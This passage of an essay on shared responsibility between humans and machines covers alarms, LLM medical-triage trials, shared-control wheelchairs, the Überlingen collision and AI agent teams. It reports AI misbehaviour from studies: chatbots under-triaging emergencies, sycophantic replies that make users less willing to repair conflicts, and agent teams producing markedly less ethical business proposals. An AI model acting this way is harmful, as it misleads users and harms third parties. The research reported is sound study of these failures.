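How much a driver ought to notice depends partly on how well people can monitor machines. Cañas reports that Kyriakidis and colleagues interviewed 12 human-factors experts, who said almost unanimously that poor human monitoring was the main obstacle to automation living up to expectations. This is expert opinion rather than measurement, but it matters for the ethics of the crash because a manufacturer that tells drivers to watch the system constantly has reason to expect many of them to do it badly. A driver whose attention drifts breaks the rule and so is not role-correct, but the manufacturer can also be criticized for relying on that rule. Cañas's thesis needs a case in which neither the driver nor the manufacturer has done anything wrong.

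Designers use alarms to make up for poor monitoring, but how well an alarm works depends partly on what the driver has to do in response. Cañas describes an experiment by Mishler and Chen that compared two kinds of alarm. With the first, drivers had to take control of the car. With the second, the car stayed in automatic mode while it tried to correct its own error, and drivers pressed a green button if the correction looked right or a red one if it did not. Drivers responded faster and more accurately when they only had to take over.

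Too many false alarms can also make people respond late to a true one, or not at all, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. Cañas reports that people tend to stop paying attention to an alarm once it is wrong more than 10 per cent of the time, and may switch it off. He gives the same threshold, 90 per cent accuracy, for trust in automation generally, citing a 2004 review by John Lee and Katrina See.

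The threshold is less clear than it looks, because an alarm can be reliable in one sense and unreliable in another. Suppose a hazard occurs on 1 in 1,000 stretches of road, and an alarm sounds on 99 per cent of hazardous stretches and 1 per cent of safe ones. Over 100,000 stretches, it sounds 99 times for a real hazard and 999 times when there is none. The alarm classifies 99 per cent of stretches correctly, but only about 9 per cent of its warnings are correct.

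An engineer who tests this alarm can truthfully report 99 per cent accuracy, and a driver who expects the next alarm to be false is also right about the odds. But a 9 per cent chance of a pedestrian in the road is more than enough reason to look up, so ignoring the alarm is still subjectively wrong. A driver who looks up half a second late because of habit has a better excuse than one who ignores it.

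### The search-and-rescue experiment

Cañas draws his most explicit moral conclusion from an experiment by Chiou and colleagues. Sixty participants each worked with a robot searching a partly collapsed building in the video game Minecraft. They believed the robot was autonomous, but a trained researcher controlled it. Each participant, called the navigator, watched the robot's video feed, exchanged text messages with the robot, and marked victims and structural changes on an old floor plan.

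The robot sometimes left its planned route because debris blocked the way or a new opening offered a short cut. The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 15:

- In the first group, the robot explained every change of plan without waiting for a question.
- In the second, it explained only when the navigator asked.
- The third had the same robot as the second, but the navigators had practised starting conversations with it.
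- In the fourth, the robot never explained, and replied politely that it was unable to help.

Each pair completed two 20-minute missions. Chiou and colleagues measured performance by the share of victims that the navigator recorded correctly, and shared situation awareness by the accuracy of the other changes to the map. The groups did not differ significantly overall in either measure, or in the workload navigators reported. In a comparison of individual groups, navigators whose robot always explained drew better maps than those who had practised asking, but not significantly better than those whose robot never explained.

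Cañas reports, consistent with the results, that unnecessary explanations did not improve the team. Cañas's further claim that they increase the operator's mental load and may lead to errors does not fit the results, because reported workload rose between the first mission and the harder second one but did not differ significantly between the groups. Chiou and colleagues recommend that robots volunteer explanations and also answer further questions. In their statistical model, a moderate number of explanations was associated with better performance. They suggest that explanations may have mattered little here because navigators could often see the reason for a detour on the video feed.

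Cañas concludes that even if the robot and operator each act morally, what they do together is not necessarily more moral. The experiment measured victims and maps, so this conclusion needs a premise connecting performance with ethics. That premise might be that a real rescue team does something ethically wrong if it misses a survivor because its members communicate badly. This is plausible, but it would support the conclusion only if the explanations had made the teams perform worse, and Chiou and colleagues did not find that they had.

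The robot and the navigators were at least roughly role-correct, since the researchers designed the robot to make no mistakes and the navigators did the job as instructed. But if an explanation was unnecessary, giving it was not obviously the objectively right act, because a robot that follows a rule of always explaining can send a message its partner would be better off without.

### A trial of chatbots and medical decisions

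A much larger experiment gives better evidence that information can be lost between capable partners. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs), the systems behind AI chatbots, help ordinary people decide what to do about symptoms. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and collected the data between August and October 2024.

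Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a severe headache, and revised them until they all agreed on the right level of care for each. The five options ranged from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the medical conditions that could explain each scenario. Each participant then imagined being the patient, chose a level of care and named the conditions that led to that choice.

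The researchers randomly assigned participants to a control group or to one of three models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups supplied 600 responses.

Bean and colleagues also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and later searched the conversations for the conditions that the models had mentioned to participants:

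| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named a relevant condition in conversation with a participant | Chose the right level of care when given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The participants who used chatbots did far worse than the models had done alone. With each model, they named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of their final answers and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2 per cent. The control group chose the right level of care about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users.

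The table shows a larger loss after a model mentioned a relevant condition than before. On average, the models named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases alone and in about 69 per cent of conversations, a loss of 26 percentage points. At least another 34 points were lost between the conversation and the participant's final answer. Part of this second loss may come from the scoring, because one matching condition was enough for a correct answer and participants listed fewer conditions than the models mentioned.

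The researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, to see what participants left out. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information needed. Participants mentioned further symptoms later in seven of these 16, sometimes because the model asked. Some participants asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which narrowed the range of possible replies. One seems to have held back details to test the model's suggestions.

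Participants also struggled to tell which of the models' suggestions were correct. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34 per cent were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 per cent were correct, only slightly better than if they had chosen at random from those the models mentioned. Two participants apparently judged the advice as they would judge a person's, and one of them said that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

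### Whether the participants and the models acted correctly

Some of these failures do not fit Cañas's thesis, because the model was wrong. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) quotes a message about a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or a tension headache. The participant clearly described alarming symptoms, so it is hard to call the reply correct in any sense that matters to a patient.

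Other conversations come closer to being cases where reasonable acts combine badly. Suppose someone leaves out a symptom because nothing suggests that it matters, and the model gives the most likely explanation for the symptoms the person did report. The omission is subjectively right, and by analogy so is the reply, provided that answering immediately was better than asking another question.

That proviso is hard to meet in medicine, where doctors expect patients to leave things out. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between what a patient says and the organised case that a medical test presents. Doctors close this gap by taking a history. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the history agreed with the finally accepted one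 in 66 cases.

*MedRoundsQA* (2026) examines how models handle this part of the job. Its annotators classified 943 failed consultations by GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini-2.5-Flash. In 30 per cent, the model never asked the few questions human reviewers considered decisive. In 40 per cent, it hedged or recommended general tests even after it had enough evidence for a diagnosis. By the standard for a doctor's role, these are the model's failures, not innocent misunderstandings. If no specification requires a general chatbot to take a history, the same reply can be role-correct for the chatbot but negligent for a doctor.

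A person who picks the wrong condition from a list of plausible ones may also be acting reasonably, since most people cannot tell a likely diagnosis from an unlikely one. Medical training seems to help. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 medical students, those with a language model gave the correct top diagnosis 77.5 per cent of the time, against 32.4 per cent for those without. The students knew more than Bean's participants but also worked on different cases, so comparing the two trials does not isolate the effect of expertise. The trials do show that poor results are not inevitable when people work with such models.

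The potential victim in Bean's trial also differs from Cañas's pedestrian, because the user who would suffer from a missed diagnosis took part in the exchange. A parent asking a chatbot about a child's headache is a closer match, because the child depends on how the parent describes the headache and interprets the reply.

The trial also affects what developers can claim not to have known. In early 2024, a developer might reasonably have thought that a model with excellent medical knowledge would give users good advice. But a developer who has read these results has reason to expect users to omit symptoms and misjudge the model's suggestions. Releasing a similar product with the same design is then harder to justify, even if the user's misunderstanding is innocent.

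### Newer models

The models in the trial date from 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether their users will benefit. Their own results give some reason for doubt, because in several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on relevant medical exam questions while the people using it scored below 20 per cent in the trial.

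They also replaced the participants with patients simulated by GPT-4o. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases, far more often than the real participants, but they did well in different scenarios from real people. Better results with simulated users would therefore not show that the problem has been solved.

Most tests of newer models leave out the human user, including one of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports 960 responses to variations on 60 cases that clinicians wrote. The system recommended too little care in 52 per cent of emergencies. For some patients with failing breathing, it recommended an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours instead of a visit to an emergency department.

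*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the format of such a test changes the result. For example, a model that must answer with a single letter cannot add the qualifications that a written answer could contain. Whoever writes up the case has also decided which facts matter, which is a large part of triage. But the paper's two studies do not support the claim that natural conversation restores the models' abilities. Whether a model "acts correctly alone" therefore depends partly on how the evaluator asks the question.

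Results from later in 2026 are mixed. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026), GPT-5.5 gave the highest share of acceptable answers to patients' questions about breathing problems, but all three models tested sometimes recommended too little care. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested a situation closer to Bean's problem by removing the second half of the user's last message. GPT-5.5 answered one shortened message with a detailed three-month plan for postpartum depression, without noting that important information might be missing. A version of Claude Opus produced no substantive failure of this kind in 50 items, so a model can at least notice that a message is incomplete.

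Researchers have begun to test whether a different design helps real users. Tundra Space's *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public* lists a randomised trial, sponsored by Lahore University of Management Sciences, that compares a standard chatbot with a structured interface. The structured interface is meant to address the two problems in Bean's trial, incomplete descriptions of symptoms and poor interpretation of advice. If it works with the same underlying model, the result will support Cañas's view that designers should consider the interaction as well as each partner.

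### Small biases that grow

A misreading can also build up over many exchanges that each look harmless. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants in which interacting with biased AI systems made people's own judgements more biased. The effect was significantly larger than in interactions between people. Glickman and Sharot attribute the difference both to AI systems' tendency to amplify bias and to how people perceive them. Participants were often unaware of how much the AI had influenced them.

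A simple calculation, which is not taken from their data, shows why both factors matter. Let *b* be the bias in people's judgements, in percentage points. An AI system learns from those judgements and produces a bias of *kb*. People then move a fraction *w* of the way from their own view towards the system's, so their new bias is

*b* + *w*(*kb* − *b*) = *b*[1 + *w*(*k* − 1)].

Suppose people sort evenly balanced cases into two categories and put 52 per cent of them in the first, so *b* is 2. If the system doubles the bias and people move a quarter of the way towards the system's bias, each round multiplies their bias by 1.25. After five rounds, with the system retrained each time, people put about 56 per cent in the first category. The bias does not grow if the system copies it (*k* = 1) or if people ignore the system (*w* = 0).

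In this example, the system is role-correct if its specification is to reproduce the pattern in human judgements, although an engineer who knew about the amplification would have reason to change that specification. A person can be subjectively right to give some weight to a usually accurate system, especially when there is no sign of its influence. The biased judgements are still mistaken, and someone who loses a job or a loan because of one has not received the objectively right decision.

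Chatbots that flatter their users can affect third parties more directly. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises research by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026, which found that excessively agreeable replies can make users trust the chatbot more and become less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict with another person. The chatbot usually has only the user's account of a quarrel, and the user may take its agreement for an independent opinion. A user who knows the account was one-sided has less excuse for this mistake than the driver had for trusting the dashboard symbol.

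## When human and machine share control

When a person and a machine have separate tasks, either can misread what the other is doing. Engineers can prevent some misreadings by letting both act on the same controls, so that each can make up for the other's mistakes. But the two may then give different commands, and the system needs a rule for combining them into one movement. Under some rules, that movement can cause a collision even though either command alone would have been safe.

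### Averaging two commands

*Blending* combines the two commands into one, usually as a weighted average. If *h* is the human's command, *m* is the machine's and *a* is the human's share of control, between 0 and 1, the combined command is

*u* = *a*·*h* + (1 − *a*)·*m*.

Suppose a powered wheelchair is heading straight for a pillar. Allowing for the width of the chair, the pillar blocks everything up to 1 metre on each side of the straight path. The person steers to pass 2 metres to the right (+2), and the machine steers to pass 2 metres to the left (−2). Either command would clear the pillar. The blend is

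*u* = 2*a* − 2(1 − *a*) = 4*a* − 2.

The chair hits the pillar if *u* is between −1 and 1, which happens whenever *a* is between 0.25 and 0.75. Equal shares send the chair into the middle of the pillar. A person with a share of 0.9 would pass it 1.6 metres to the right.

Averaging is harmless if every position between the two commands is safe. If the person's command was 2 metres to the right and the machine's was 3, no share could cause a collision. The danger comes from an obstacle between the two commands. Changing the share gradually does not remove this danger, because a share that moves from 0.9 to 0.1 passes through the dangerous range, and the chair may reach the pillar while the share is in that range.

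Both commands can be role-correct, because each partner's job was to find a way round the pillar. The person's command can also be subjectively right if nothing showed which way the machine was steering, and by analogy so can the machine's. But neither command was objectively right. With equal shares of control, either partner could have prevented the collision, the person by steering left or the machine by steering right. This makes the case more like the night-time car crash than that of the surgeons Slice and Patch, neither of whom could have improved the outcome alone. Unlike the driver in the crash, the person in the wheelchair need not have misread any signal.

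### Planning for both partners at once

In *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015), the robotics researcher Pete Trautman proves that blending is a special case of a more general method, which assigns a probability to each combination of paths that the operator, the machine and any people nearby might take. A combination is more probable if the machine's path is safe and efficient, the operator's path fits the commands so far, and the two paths are close together. The software finds the most probable combination and carries out the machine's part of it.

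Trautman derives blending from this method by assuming that the operator will do exactly what the latest command indicates and that the machine has a single preferred path, with some spread around it. The human's share is then *a* = *s*/(*s* + *g*), where *s* is the variance of the machine's plan and *g* is how much disagreement the designer tolerates. The less certain the machine's plan, the larger the human's share. But these assumptions leave out the machine's other safe route, so the result is a point between the two commands even if a pillar is there.

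Trautman also proves that blending is not, in general, the best way to balance safety, efficiency and agreement with the operator, and points out that it can average two safe paths into an unsafe one. The wheelchair example proves this last point. In a later, less technical paper, *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, Trautman (2016) adds that it can be very hard to predict when such a failure will occur.

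The general method would handle the pillar as follows, using invented numbers. Suppose the software estimates an 80 per cent chance that the person means to go right and a 20 per cent chance that they mean to go left. For the machine's own path, it gives left a weight of 0.55 and right 0.45. For each combination of the person's path and the machine's, it multiplies the probability by the weight, then multiplies the result by 0.135 if the paths are on opposite sides. This penalty comes from Trautman's formula for agreement, exp(−*d*²/2*g*), with a disagreement *d* of 4 metres and *g* equal to 4.

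| | Machine goes left | Machine goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Person means to go left** | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| **Person means to go right** | 0.06 | 0.36 |

Going straight is not an option, because the machine's model gives no weight to a path through the pillar. Unlike Whiff and Poof with their buttons, the software compares all four combinations. The best is for the human and the machine both to go right, so the machine goes right instead of taking the route it would have taken alone.

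This method treats the person's command as evidence of what they want, not as an order, and the software may give other evidence more weight. Trautman's example is a driver who has been reading, looks up, wrongly thinks the car is about to crash and jerks the wheel. The software ignores the driver because it finds no reasonable path into oncoming traffic. Ignoring the driver is reassuring if the software is right about the road, but a driver who has noticed something the sensors missed would want it to follow the command.

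Trautman calls the method optimal, meaning optimal according to the probabilities in the model. As Trautman acknowledges, nobody knows all the probabilities in advance, so engineers have to approximate them. The 2016 paper supports the method with thought experiments, not trials with drivers or wheelchair users. Trautman reports that a related method roughly tripled safety and efficiency in real-world tests, but the robots in those tests moved through crowds without a human operator.

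A simpler remedy is to keep blending and add a collision guard that ignores unsafe human commands. Trautman objects that such a guard can override a person who knows more than the machine. In one example, an operator steers a robot towards a crowd waiting for a lift, knowing from a signal that the lift is coming and the crowd will soon clear. The guard sends the robot to the edge of the corridor, where it gets stuck beside the people boarding. At the pillar, the guard would not help, because both original commands are safe. To help there, it would have to check the blended command and then choose one partner's command over the other's.

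### Guarantees that depend on how the person behaves

Engineers can also try to prove that a shared-control system is safe before anyone uses it. Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control*, do this for a wheelchair that must reach the exit of a room without hitting a robotic vacuum cleaner. Their method has four steps:

1. Record people's commands in a simulation, and infer how likely a person is to choose each direction in each position.
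2. Calculate how often someone who steers like this would reach the exit safely.
3. Find the smallest change to those probabilities that raises the success rate to a required level.
4. Work out what the machine must contribute so that the blend of the two produces the changed behaviour.

The method blends probabilities instead of positions, because "up" and "right" have no useful average. At the pillar, this kind of blend would pick left or right at random, but never the middle. In a room of 8 by 8 squares, one participant's steering had a 54.6 per cent chance of success. The method raised this above the required 70 per cent without changing the probability of any choice by more than about 3 percentage points.

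"Provably correct" means that the system meets its specification, and a specification of 70 per cent allows the wheelchair to crash or fail to arrive in up to 30 per cent of attempts. Designers can require a higher success rate, but the person may then lose much more control. For a simulated drone, a required success rate of 70 per cent with a generous time limit changed the operator's choices by at most 5.4 percentage points, while a required rate of 90 per cent with a tight time limit changed them by up to 59.8 points.

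The proof also assumes that the person steers as they did in the recordings. Cubuktepe and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes people always try to satisfy the specification and do not adapt to the machine's help. People may well steer less carefully once they notice that the wheelchair avoids obstacles. Suppose that, in a risky position, the person made a dangerous choice 10 per cent of the time in the recordings, the machine never does, and their choices are weighted equally. The blended choice is then dangerous 5 per cent of the time. If the person relaxes and makes the dangerous choice 40 per cent of the time, that rises to 20 per cent.

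An engineer could certify this wheelchair on good evidence, and the user could relax because it was certified. Both might be subjectively right, at least until evidence emerged that users were relaxing, but the wheelchair would still be less safe than either believed.

### Giving control to one partner at a time

Under *switching*, only one partner has control at any moment. This is the same as blending with *a* equal to 0 or 1, so the wheelchair passes the pillar safely on whichever side the partner in control has chosen. Cubuktepe and colleagues note that switching can make people less satisfied, because they usually like to keep as much control as possible. It can also put the wrong partner in charge. If touching the steering wheel gives the driver full control, the startled driver in Trautman's example can swerve into another car.

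Switching therefore needs a way to decide who should have control. One option is to let the AI decide. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simple maze game. A person and a language model each had a playing piece, and they won when either piece reached the target. Only one piece could move per turn. The model chose whether to move its own piece, ask the person to move in a recommended direction, or hand over the move without a recommendation. The person could ignore the recommendation.

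The researchers varied the starting positions so that the model's piece was two steps closer to the target, the person's piece was two steps closer, or both were equally close. Each model played 40 games in each condition. Beforehand, the researchers tested how often each model could solve a similar maze alone.

| Model | Solved the maze alone | Involved the person first when the model was closer | When equally close | When the person was closer |
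|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 100% | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Command R | 22% | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

The three strong models usually gave the first move to whoever was closer. Command R, a much weaker model from 2024, did not. It involved people more often overall than the others did, so someone who looked only at that rate could have mistaken it for the most co-operative partner. The strong models still kept the first move in about a fifth of the games in which the person was closer, so the pair lost at least one turn.

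None of the models handed over a first move without recommending a direction. That was sensible in this game, because the model had access to the whole maze and the person saw only the part around their own piece. The experiment did not test whether a model would defer to someone with information it lacked, like the operator who heard the lift. It was also small, with four human players, all of whom co-wrote the paper, and Li and colleagues present their comparisons as descriptive only.

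### The collision at Überlingen

A fixed rule of priority can also decide who has control. Aviation needed such a rule once airliners carried systems that could contradict air traffic controllers. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 from Moscow and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died, including the Tupolev's 60 passengers. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft.

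Each aircraft carried a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks other aircraft by exchanging radio signals with them. At high altitude, it gives a first warning about 48 seconds before the calculated point of closest approach. At about 35 seconds, it issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb, descend or limit the rate of either. The systems on two aircraft co-ordinate, so that if one crew is told to climb, the other is told to descend. TCAS shares the decision about where to fly with the pilots and the controller, but it does not move the aircraft's controls.

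Germany's air-accident investigators, the Bundesstelle für Flugunfalluntersuchung (BFU), reconstructed the last minute from flight recorders, radio and radar data in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). Both aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet. Times are in Coordinated Universal Time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:30 | The Boeing's copilot hands the controls to the captain and goes to the lavatory. |
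| 21:34:36 | The Tupolev's commander reports seeing the Boeing, and then notes from the display that it is at the same altitude. |
| 21:34:42 | TCAS gives the first warning in both cockpits. The aircraft are 9.9 nautical miles apart. |
| 21:34:49 | The controller starts to tell the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet. |
| 21:34:56 | The Tupolev starts to descend as the controller finishes speaking. At the same moment, TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. |
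| 21:34:58 | The Boeing's captain switches off the autopilot and starts to descend. |
| 21:34:59 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the instruction to climb. The instructor, who is in charge of the flight, replies that the controller is guiding them down. |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend, and the instructor acknowledges it. |
| 21:35:05 | The Tupolev's commander steepens the descent. |
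| 21:35:10 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster, and the captain complies. |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew tells the controller that they are making a TCAS descent. |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster. The copilot points this out, but the aircraft keeps descending. |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

The controller planned for the Tupolev to pass below the Boeing. If the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet and the Tupolev had flown the path it did, they would have been about 1,100 feet apart. The two TCAS units' plan was for the Tupolev to pass above. The US Federal Aviation Administration concludes in *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* that there would have been no collision if both crews had followed the TCAS plan. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller's plan, and the Boeing's crew followed the TCAS plan. As with the wheelchair, combining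 two safe plans produced a collision, although here the plans were not averaged.

### Which instruction had priority

The rules in force that night did not clearly answer this question. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets worldwide standards, stated in one document that pilots must avoid manoeuvring in the opposite direction to an advisory. Another ICAO document described TCAS information as an aid and left pilots "full authority" to choose how to resolve a conflict. European guidance more clearly advised pilots to follow TCAS if it conflicted with a controller's instructions.

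The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control and to looking out of the window. A later chapter required pilots to follow an advisory even when it conflicted with a controller's clearance, unless they invoked emergency authority. Investigators thought a reader could take "backup" to mean that the controller's instructions always took priority.

The Tupolev's manual was also inconsistent. One passage described looking out for other aircraft and correctly following controllers' instructions as the most important means of avoiding collisions, with TCAS as an additional instrument. Another prohibited pilots from starting a manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS advisory. Russia's right-of-way rule required a pilot who saw traffic on the left at the same altitude to descend. The Boeing was on the Tupolev's left, though the flight was outside Russia. The Boeing operator's manual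 was much clearer and required pilots to follow an advisory immediately and never manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

The two crews had also trained differently. The Boeing's pilots had practised responding to advisories in a simulator. The Tupolev's pilots had passed a TCAS course and practised in a cockpit on the ground, but their airline had no simulator with TCAS. According to the airline, they had never encountered an advisory in flight.

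### How far each party was correct

BFU identified two immediate causes. The controller did not notice the conflict in time, and the Tupolev's crew kept descending after TCAS instructed them to climb. BFU also identified causes in the wider system, including the contradictory rules and how the Swiss air traffic company, Skyguide, managed its night shifts. The investigation's legal purpose was to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, so its findings do not establish who was morally at fault. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that Skyguide received the most criticism and accepted that it had not run its controller training and safety management properly.

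The controller did not fully do what the role required, because controllers must keep aircraft apart and this instruction came too late to ensure the prescribed distance. But the controller had strong excuses. A colleague had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years on quiet nights. An unexpected arrival at another airport meant the controller had to move between two workstations about ten feet apart. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict alert and the main telephone system. Johnson's *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004) criticises the investigators for paying too little attention to how managers should have assessed the risks of that work beforehand.

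The instruction is easier to defend than its timing. When the controller started speaking, TCAS had not yet issued a climb or descend advisory to either crew, and sending one aircraft down was a reasonable way to separate them. Controllers had no automatic display of TCAS advisories. ICAO's rules barred them from redirecting an aircraft after its pilot reported responding to an advisory, but neither crew had reported one when the controller repeated the instruction. The choice of descent was therefore subjectively right, but objectively wrong because the Boeing was about to descend too. The controller also mistakenly told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was at 2 o'clock, ahead and to the right, when it was at about 10 o'clock, ahead and to the left, according to Flight International.

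A controller in Karlsruhe, Germany, saw the danger on radar and tried three times to phone Zurich. The FAA explains that the controller could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but regulations required co-ordinating with the responsible controller first. The controller did what the role required by following the regulations, though breaking them might have saved lives.

The Tupolev's crew acted objectively wrongly, because climbing would have prevented the collision. Whether they were role-correct depends on which passage of their manual takes precedence. The FAA reports that both crews followed the procedures they had been trained in, but it quotes only the passage that favours the controller. The BFU also quotes the prohibition on manoeuvres contrary to the advisory. The Tupolev began descending at the same moment as the advisory, so the crew arguably did not *start* a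 contrary manoeuvre. But they later steepened the descent, which is harder to reconcile with the prohibition.

It is also debatable whether their choice was subjectively right. The controller had given them an urgent instruction and repeated it, and they had only seconds to resolve a conflict they had never practised. But the copilot pointed out the instruction to climb, and a pilot who understands how TCAS co-ordinates two aircraft has reason to expect the other one to descend. Even if the crew made the wrong choice, the contradictory manual and the lack of simulator training give them a substantial excuse.

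The Boeing crew's descent was role-correct and subjectively right. They did what their manual and training required, and BFU found that they reacted correctly. They started descending within the five seconds TCAS allows. BFU considered their report to the controller late in general terms, but accepted that they made it as soon as the busy radio channel allowed. They were on the same frequency as the Tupolev, so they could have heard the controller tell it to descend. But that message did not give the Tupolev's position, and they had good reason to expect any crew to obey a TCAS advisory.

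However, because the Tupolev was descending, the Boeing should have stayed level. Even the only crew to escape criticism therefore did not do what was objectively right. An investigator who asked only whether the crew had followed the rules would miss its part in causing the collision.

Überlingen is therefore not a clear example of Cañas's thesis, because the controller was late and at least one passage of the Tupolev's manual prohibited what its crew did. A perfect example would be hard to find in this part of aviation. TCAS normally issues an advisory only after the usual means of keeping aircraft apart have failed, so somebody has usually made a mistake before the advisory and the controller's instruction conflict.

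The accident does support a narrower claim about the two crews. If the Tupolev's manual had required pilots to put the controller first, both crews would have been correct in their roles and still collided. Checking each crew against its own manual would not have revealed the problem, which was that the manuals differed.

### How the rule changed

Regulators had already had a warning on 31 January 2001, when a Japanese controller confused two flight numbers and told a Boeing 747 to descend. TCAS then instructed the 747 to climb, but its crew kept descending, while the crew of a DC-10 followed their TCAS instruction to descend. The pilots could see each other's aircraft and avoided a collision, but the 747's sudden dive seriously injured nine people. According to the FAA, Japanese investigators urged ICAO to emphasise that pilots must always comply with TCAS advisories, but their recommendations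 came out a few weeks after Überlingen. The near-collision makes it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger of unclear rules.

On 1 October 2002, the BFU recommended that ICAO give TCAS advisories priority over controllers' instructions. ICAO's council adopted changes on 13 March 2003, and they applied from 27 November that year. The new wording put more emphasis on following an advisory and not manoeuvring against it. ICAO also set a standard for what airlines' operations manuals must contain about TCAS.

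The collision at Überlingen would have been prevented if both crews had put TCAS first, or if both had put the controller first. In the second case, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet, because the controller had not told it to descend. There are good reasons to put TCAS first, even though a controller may sometimes have the better plan. TCAS is designed for cases in which the controller has missed something, and it gives the two crews matching instructions when there is no time to discuss them.

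The rule still depends on both crews obeying it, so engineers also changed the system. TCAS version 7.1, published in June 2008, can reverse its instructions in more cases where one aircraft follows another up or down, as the two aircraft did at Überlingen.

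## When a task is divided and no one attends to the whole

At Überlingen, each crew had a complete plan for avoiding the other aircraft, but the plans conflicted. When people and machines divide a task, their contributions may fit together well and still do harm, because nobody has considered their combined effect.

Suppose a lender wants to offer new loans to its customers, but not to anyone a loan would leave worse off. A manager divides the work. An AI system lists the customers most likely to accept, a copywriter drafts a friendly letter, and a clerk posts it. Many people on the list are likely to accept because they misunderstand how the loans work. If the manager had given any one of the three the whole task, including the limit, that worker would have left these people out. But the manager thought the limit too obvious to write down. The system follows its instructions, and the copywriter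 and the clerk each assume that somebody else has checked the list. All three do their assigned jobs correctly, but the lender still exploits customers who misunderstand its loans.

### Teams of AI agents compared with a single agent

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested whether teams of AI agents lose ethical limits in this way. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models they mainly studied. An agent is a language model with instructions that give it a role. The researchers gave the same task to one agent and to a team of agents that ran on the same model, had different roles and messaged each other. In the consultancy tasks, the single agent also had to simulate a discussion among a list of roles it was given, so that role-play alone could not explain a difference.

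Ten of the 12 tasks were to write a business proposal, and the researchers based each of these on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company or person. The other two were to write software. One program had to recommend 50 news articles that would get as many views as possible, from a collection in which false articles tended to get more. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

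Each result received a business score and an ethics score. For the proposals, seven language models from different companies rated the work from 1 to 7 on ethical criteria that the researchers adapted from Anthropic's published principles for Claude. For the software, the ethics score depended on the share of false articles or missed sepsis cases. Shen and colleagues say the ethics score measures how closely the output follows the developer's standard, not whether it is ethical in every sense.

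With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher on business and lower on ethics than single agents. For the proposals, the average gap in ethics was 2.92 points on the 7-point scale. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused the job more often, and refusals received almost full marks for ethics. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points.

The researchers also asked people to rate 74 of the proposals without telling them which came from teams. The raters had to judge what would happen if a company carried out the proposal, so cautious wording did not count in its favor. On a scale from 0 to 1, the teams' proposals averaged 0.38 and the single agents' 0.72. If 0 is the lowest of the four ratings and 1 the highest, these averages are close to "moderate concern" and "minor or no concern". Only one person rated each proposal, and the raters were not experts in ethics, but their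 ratings make it unlikely that the gap is due only to how the AI graders scored the proposals.

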